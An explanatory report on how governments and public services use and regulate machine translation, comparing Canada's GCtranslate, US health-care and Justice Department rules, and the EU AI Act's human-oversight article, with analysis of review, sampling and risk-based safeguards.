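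Templates avoid some of this problem. From 2028, US wireless carriers will have to support template alerts in English and 14 other languages. Translators can check a fixed sentence such as "Flash flood warning in this area" thoroughly once, and the sender then only needs to add details such as the time. Templates help less with unusual instructions, such as which bridge to avoid during an evacuation, and a local official may still use a translation tool for those.

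### Canada's translation tool

Canada's federal government is in a better position to check its translations, because it works mainly in two languages and many of its employees read both. Its AI translation tool, GCtranslate, became available across the government in June 2026 after a pilot in seven departments and agencies, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026*, from the government's professional translation service, the Translation Bureau, reports that the tool had translated about 380 million words by the end of that month, about 70% of them from English into French.

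Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026) asks employees to review the output carefully. It strongly recommends consulting the Bureau about high-visibility content and about texts where errors could affect safety, public services or the agency's legal position. This is a better test than the one in the USCIS manual on refugees' posts, because an employee who writes a bear warning in English knows that it concerns safety before translating it.

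The instruction to review is less reliable, since an employee who reads little French can follow it only by asking someone else. Employees can request a human review of an AI translation, but this adds to the translators' workload, according to The Logic's *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator*. Morrison (2026) reports in *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* that the Bureau plans to lose 339 employees over five years through retirements and resignations. If reviews slow down as a result, an employee with a notice due that afternoon may be more tempted to skip them.

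MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (November 2026) reported that GCtranslate had made a large number of errors in its first six months. That is hard to interpret for a tool used this much. At an average of 20 words per sentence, 380 million words make about 19 million sentences, so even one critical error per 10,000 sentences would add up to 1,900. The error rate for each type of text would be more useful, as would the number of errors that remained when the text reached the public.

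## Rules that require a human to review machine translation

To be useful, a rule that tells employees to review translations carefully must also settle who is able to do it. Three recent official texts differ a good deal on this: a 2024 US health-care regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, a July 2025 US Justice Department memo, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act.

| | Section 1557 rule | Justice Department memo | Article 14 |
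|---|---|---|---|
| Who must review? | A qualified human translator | Nobody | Whoever oversees the AI system |
| Must that person read both languages? | Yes | No requirement | Not specified |
| Which texts? | Critical or difficult texts in health programmes | None | Output of high-risk AI systems, which probably leaves out most translation |
| In force in December 2026? | Presumably (it was in July) | Only ever advice | No, postponed to December 2027 |

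### The US health-care rule

Section 1557 prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, so its regulations bind most US hospitals, clinics and health insurers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, an organisation that uses machine translation must have a qualified human translator review it in any of these cases:

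- the text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of someone with limited English
- "accuracy is essential"
- the original contains "complex, non-literal or technical language".

Any one of these conditions is enough to require human review. A leaflet about visiting hours probably wouldn't need it, but the instruction about a "clonazepam bridge" in Mehandru and colleagues' experiment would meet all three conditions.

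A qualified translator needs more than the ability to speak both languages. According to a summary by AI Standard of Care, a qualified translator must be proficient in written English and another language, translate accurately and impartially, know the specialist vocabulary and follow the profession's ethics. Even if she felt confident, a nurse who had learned Spanish only at school would not meet that standard.

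The rule doesn't specify what a review involves, and a translator who read only the Spanish could find it fluent and miss that the translation had dropped a "not". It also works better for outgoing text than for incoming text, because a hospital may not know that a patient's letter is critical until someone has read it.

Another difficulty is that the review requirement for machine translation has no exception for emergencies. If someone's safety is in immediate danger and no qualified interpreter is available, a hospital may temporarily rely on another adult, or even a child, to interpret. A qualified interpreter then confirms or supplements what they said. Machine translation has no such exception, although a good app may well do better than a frightened child in an emergency.

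When the US health department proposed the rule, it wrote that every study it had reviewed found error rates too high for real use, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. The best models no longer make that many errors in Spanish, but the tool a clinic uses for Somali may still do so.

The rule was still in the Code on 20 July 2026.

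### The Justice Department memo

On 1 March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States. It revoked an order from 2000 that had told federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English, but didn't require agencies to stop translating anything. Attorney General Pam Bondi explained how to carry out the new order in a 14 July memo to all federal agencies, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (Office of the Attorney General, 2025). She asked agencies to consider running some services only in English. For the rest, she encouraged them to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation".

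Bondi did not explain what responsible use involves, and the memo contains nothing about human review. She did want "mission critical" information to be "translated accurately", with a note that the English version is authoritative. That note protects the agency more than the reader. If a Spanish notice tells people to drink contaminated water, those who can't read English can't check it against the official version.

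The government's earlier advice was much stricter. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* quotes a guide on digital.gov, a General Services Administration website: "All translations should be checked by a competent human translator." Taken literally, this covers routine text, which the health-care rule does not. The Justice Department declined to comment when Nextgov asked how agencies should deal with the risks.

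Bondi promised new guidance within 180 days, or by 10 January 2026, on when agencies still need to offer help in other languages. A notice on the Department of Justice's *Limited English Proficiency* (2025) page describes the guidance as still to come, but the notice is dated 17 July 2025, three days after the memo. It is unclear whether the department has published it since.

The memo, which tells federal agencies to comply with existing law, doesn't change the health-care rule, but Bondi's legal argument could make the rule harder to enforce. She argues that language is not the same as national origin, and that Title VI, the main civil-rights law for federally funded programmes, forbids only intentional discrimination. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *President Trump and DOJ Recommended Agencies Narrow Language Access Resources* (2025) disputes her reading of the main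 Supreme Court case, *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). According to the paper, the ruling stopped people from suing under Title VI over unintentional discrimination but left the law's protections unchanged. Section 1557 borrows Title VI's ban on national-origin discrimination, so officials who agree with Bondi may be reluctant to punish a hospital for skipping a review.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

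Article 14 mentions automation bias explicitly. The people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it. These requirements could help an official who reads Spanish but trusts the software, though not one who reads no Spanish. One could argue that overseeing a translation requires knowing both languages, but the article doesn't specify this. Carnat (2024), in *Human, all too human*, doubts that Article 14 deals adequately with automation bias even in general, and recommends adding steps that make users think before they accept an answer.

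Most translation software probably won't count as high-risk under the Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes helping police to evaluate the reliability of evidence and helping authorities to examine asylum applications. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists translation among the tasks that do not count as evaluating evidence. If police in an EU country arrested someone over a mistranslated "good morning", the translation software would apparently fall outside the evidence category. It could still be high-risk as part of a larger system, such as one that scans people's posts and flags likely extremists.

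The rules for asylum are less clear. The AI Act exempts systems that only prepare material for a later assessment, on the reasoning that such a task can have very little effect on that assessment. *Recital 53*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives "translation of initial documents" as an example.

This is hard to believe of an applicant's own account. In the Afghan case, a judge doubted a woman because a tool had apparently changed "I" to "we" in her written statement. *Reaching multilingual communities* (Orrego-Carmona, Ghosh and Valdez, 2026) describes similar findings by Giustini (2024) about women seeking asylum in the UK, where written questionnaires have replaced some interviews. The women were considered less credible when the machine-translated answers in these initial documents didn't match what they said in later interviews.

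The recital doesn't define "initial documents". It could mean only documents such as certificates and covering letters, and the Commission's draft somewhat supports this narrow reading. The exemption covers output that is a general input to the decision, such as supplementary information, but not systems that materially influence the outcome. An applicant's statement is often the main evidence. But the company that supplies the software itself assesses whether the system is exempt, and it can easily use recital 53 to argue that it is. The company would have to document its reasoning and register the system.

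Article 14 is even less likely to apply when an official pastes a letter into a general translation tool, because whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its supplier intended. An authority that formally adopted such a tool for examining asylum claims might take on the supplier's duties. Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026) explains that this happens when someone changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

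The Commission sensibly holds that a supplier can't make a system low-risk just by requiring a person to be involved. The US Department of Homeland Security did roughly the opposite when it gave ICE's software for translating emails and phone contents a lower status because a human reviews the output.

None of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including asylum and police work, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission planned to adopt the final version of its guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), so the guidelines' treatment of translation could still change.

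### What public service staff do

Staff often use machine translation whether or not their employer has a policy on it. *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* (Vieira, 2024) surveyed 2,520 people in health and social care, legal services, the emergency services and the police. A third (829) had used machine translation at work. About 18% of these users did so at least once a week, 22% once a month and 48% a few times a year. Most had used it for frontline tasks such as talking to patients, and 96% had used Google Translate.

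Workplace training had never covered machine translation for 72% of users, and another 8% had received no workplace training. Even so, about 89% felt at least somewhat confident that they could overcome a language barrier with machine translation, and more than 80% agreed that it had worked well for their purposes.

They were poorly placed to judge that. The most common translation was from English into Polish, but 93% of users were native English speakers, and the foreign languages they most often knew were French, Spanish and German. Orrego-Carmona and colleagues describe Swiss research by Delorme Benites and colleagues that shows this problem. Refugees and frontline workers held simulated conversations through translation tools and reported that the conversations went smoothly, but professional interpreters who were watching noticed omissions and wrong pronouns.

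*Automatic translation in public services* (İlkılıç, Koponen and Nurminen, 2026) reports equally high confidence in a Finnish survey from autumn 2025, in which 95% of 368 users felt at least somewhat confident. These users may have had better reason for confidence, because they mostly translated between Finnish, Swedish and English, which they usually knew to some extent, and 42% remembered training that mentioned the tools. Neither survey used a representative sample, and the Finnish one included many police officers but few health workers.

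Banning machine translation doesn't necessarily stop staff from using it. National Health Service (NHS) guidance for primary care in England advises against it, but 15% of Vieira's users believed their employer recommended it. One nurse explained that interpreters "have to be booked and rarely match the times" when staff need them. A review by do Carmo, cited by İlkılıç and colleagues, found that a large majority of NHS organisations had no policy, risk assessment or clear line of responsibility for these tools. An employer that assumes nobody uses machine translation has no reason to arrange for anyone to check the output.

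### When approval is not review

Suppose a department does have a rule, under which an official must approve every translation before it goes out. There is a simple argument that this may achieve nothing:

1. Review protects people from errors only if the reviewer can detect them.
2. An official who can't read one of the languages mostly can't detect them.
3. So that official's approval is not review.

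Approval has uses besides checking the translation. The official can confirm that the English is right and that the notice should go out, and the public knows whom to hold responsible. These are good reasons to keep the approval step, but they don't make the Spanish more accurate.

The second premise depends on the word "mostly". An official can notice that a phone number is missing, or that the text is in the wrong script, as FEMA's Iñupiaq brochure was. Checking aids allow an official to catch more. The question is then how much an approval tells us about the translation, and this is easy to calculate. Let *e* be the share of translations that are bad, *d* the share of bad ones the official rejects, and *f* the share of good ones the official rejects by mistake. After review:

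share of approved translations that are bad = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

If *d* and *f* are equal, the answer is *e*. An official who is as likely to reject a good translation as a bad one adds nothing, even if they reject a lot. The table assumes that 5% of translations are bad. Its middle rows use the results of Ki and colleagues' experiment on sharing Covid-19 guidance, and the last row is an assumption.

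| Who approves | Bad ones rejected | Good ones rejected | Approved ones that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official who approves everything | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| English speaker without an aid | 51% | 27% | 3.4% |
| English speaker with an answer table | 69% | 15% | 1.9% |
| Good bilingual reviewer | 90% | 2% | 0.5% |

The argument holds for an official who approves everything, but it is too strong for one who uses a good aid. Even without an aid, Ki and colleagues' participants did somewhat better than chance, though their task was easier than most office work. An official approving the fortieth Somali notice of the month would probably be much closer to the first row.

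Approval can also do harm if colleagues think it means more than it does. A manager who sees a signature may assume that somebody has compared the translation with the original, and decide not to pay a translator. A form could prevent this with separate lines for the person who approved the notice and the person who checked the translation, with the second left blank if nobody checked it.

### Reviewing a sample

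A department that can't afford to have every translation reviewed could pay qualified reviewers to read a random sample. Their reviews would show whether the tool is good enough for a given language and kind of text, which the official using it can't judge.

The sample has to be fairly large. If 1% of a tool's translations contained a critical error, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if careful reviewers read 300 translations and find no critical error, the department can be reasonably sure the rate is below 1%. To be equally sure that it is below 0.1%, the reviewers would have to read about 3,000 and find none.

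At five minutes each, 300 translations take 25 hours to check. Checking that many in each of twelve languages would take 300 hours, and the department would have to repeat at least part of the work whenever the supplier changed the tool. Good results for appointment letters would also be weak evidence of how well the tool translates court notices. The checking is a modest amount of work for an agency that sends out hundreds of thousands of translations a year, but too much for a small charity, which would have to rely on tests published by others.

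Sampling doesn't protect people whose translations were not in the sample. If the critical error rate is 0.5%, a department that sends 10,000 letters will still send about 50 with a critical error. Sampling also wouldn't satisfy the US health-care rule, which requires a qualified translator to review each translation that meets one of the conditions.

### Fixed phrases

A translator can prepare wording in advance for messages that staff can predict. Some UK workers already do something similar. In Vieira's survey, 29% of the 440 people who combined machine translation with other methods used printouts with pictures or set phrases.

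Pre-translated cards would suit police searches particularly well. Trooper Wolting's request to search a car was predictable, and a card that asked the question in correct Spanish and explained that the driver may refuse would have avoided the argument about *buscar*. It would have cost very little, and a court could later have read exactly what the driver read.

Fixed phrases are less simple when staff need to fill in a detail. In English, "Do not drink the tap water before ___" works with any day of the week. In Polish, the name of the day changes form after the word for "before", so *piątek* (Friday) becomes *piątkiem*. The translator would have to supply all seven days in the right form, which is easy if planned in advance.

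The larger problem is that a nurse can show a patient a perfect translation of "What happened?" but not understand the reply. Questions that patients can answer by pointing, nodding or writing a number avoid this, but they prevent the patient from mentioning something the nurse didn't think to ask about. Staff will still need an interpreter or a translation tool for the rest of the conversation.

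### Sorting texts by risk

The health-care rule already reserves qualified reviewers for texts where errors matter most or are most likely. Choosing texts by risk becomes more important as the tools improve. If 5% of texts contain a critical error and a reviewer catches 90% of them, the reviewer finds one in about every 22 texts. If only 0.1% contain one, the reviewer has to read about 1,100 texts to find one. That much reading may be worthwhile for surgical consent forms, but not for parking notices.

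Organisations in the English West Midlands do some of this informally. Orrego-Carmona and colleagues asked 45 people, mostly managers in charities and local government, how their organisations translated different parts of their websites. For general pages, they most often mentioned unedited machine translation. Ten said their organisations left out legal content, eight said a person edited the machine translation of it, and seven said they used the machine translation unedited. Six people from charities reported using unedited translation for legal content, and no one from local government did.

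Leaving the legal pages untranslated avoids mistranslation, but the people who need those pages then have only the English version. The organisation won't see the harm this causes, so the decision may seem safer than it is.

The sorting also has to consider the risk of error in each language, because machine translation usually needs the most checking in languages with few speakers. Until April 2025, Justice Department guidance told organisations with federal funding to weigh how many people spoke a language, how often they came into contact with the service, how important the service was, and what resources were available, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14224 "Designating English as the Official Language of the United States"* (2025). That is a reasonable way to share out a translation budget, but it favours languages with many speakers.

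Staff can sort outgoing text by risk because they can read the original. A Belgian project described by Orrego-Carmona and colleagues shows what low-risk text might look like. Staff at seven asylum reception centres sent residents practical WhatsApp messages, which software translated into 17 languages. Staff and residents liked the system. The researchers warned that institutions might come to rely on it for more than the simple messages it was designed for. This could easily happen if the same button also translated letters about asylum claims.

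Incoming text is harder to sort because the official can't read it, so it makes more sense to sort it by what the official is about to do. An immigration office could let staff use software to read everything that arrives, but require a qualified reviewer to check any translation before the office relies on it to refuse a claim, detain someone or doubt their honesty. In the Afghan case, a reviewer would have compared the Pashto statement with the English before the court rejected the claim. This rule wouldn't help with a message like the detainee's note about insulin, which looked routine in translation, so messages from people in custody or in hospital would still need a reader who knows the language.

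### When speed matters more

All these safeguards take time, and sometimes people are better off with an unchecked translation now than a checked one later. Michael Boyce, who used to run the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps, wants agencies to test AI translations with users, but he told Nextgov that not using the tools also creates risks. Of the 40 people who told Orrego-Carmona and colleagues how their organisation translated its website, 17 said it published in only one language.

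Suppose the water department needs to warn 1,000 Spanish speakers not to drink the water, and a translator can't review the notice until tomorrow. If there is a 2% chance that the software has reversed the warning, sending it now will tell 20 people, on average, to drink the water. Waiting will leave all 1,000 without a warning they can read until tomorrow. Sending it now is the better choice unless a false message does at least 50 times as much harm as no message.

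The department should still have a translator read the notice the next day and send a correction if necessary. The health-care rule has the same arrangement for emergencies when a relative interprets, and extending it to machine translation would be reasonable. Reviewing the translation afterward works only where a correction can undo most of the harm. A deportation or an operation can't be corrected the next day, and an asylum decision that has already taken months can usually wait another day for someone to read the original.
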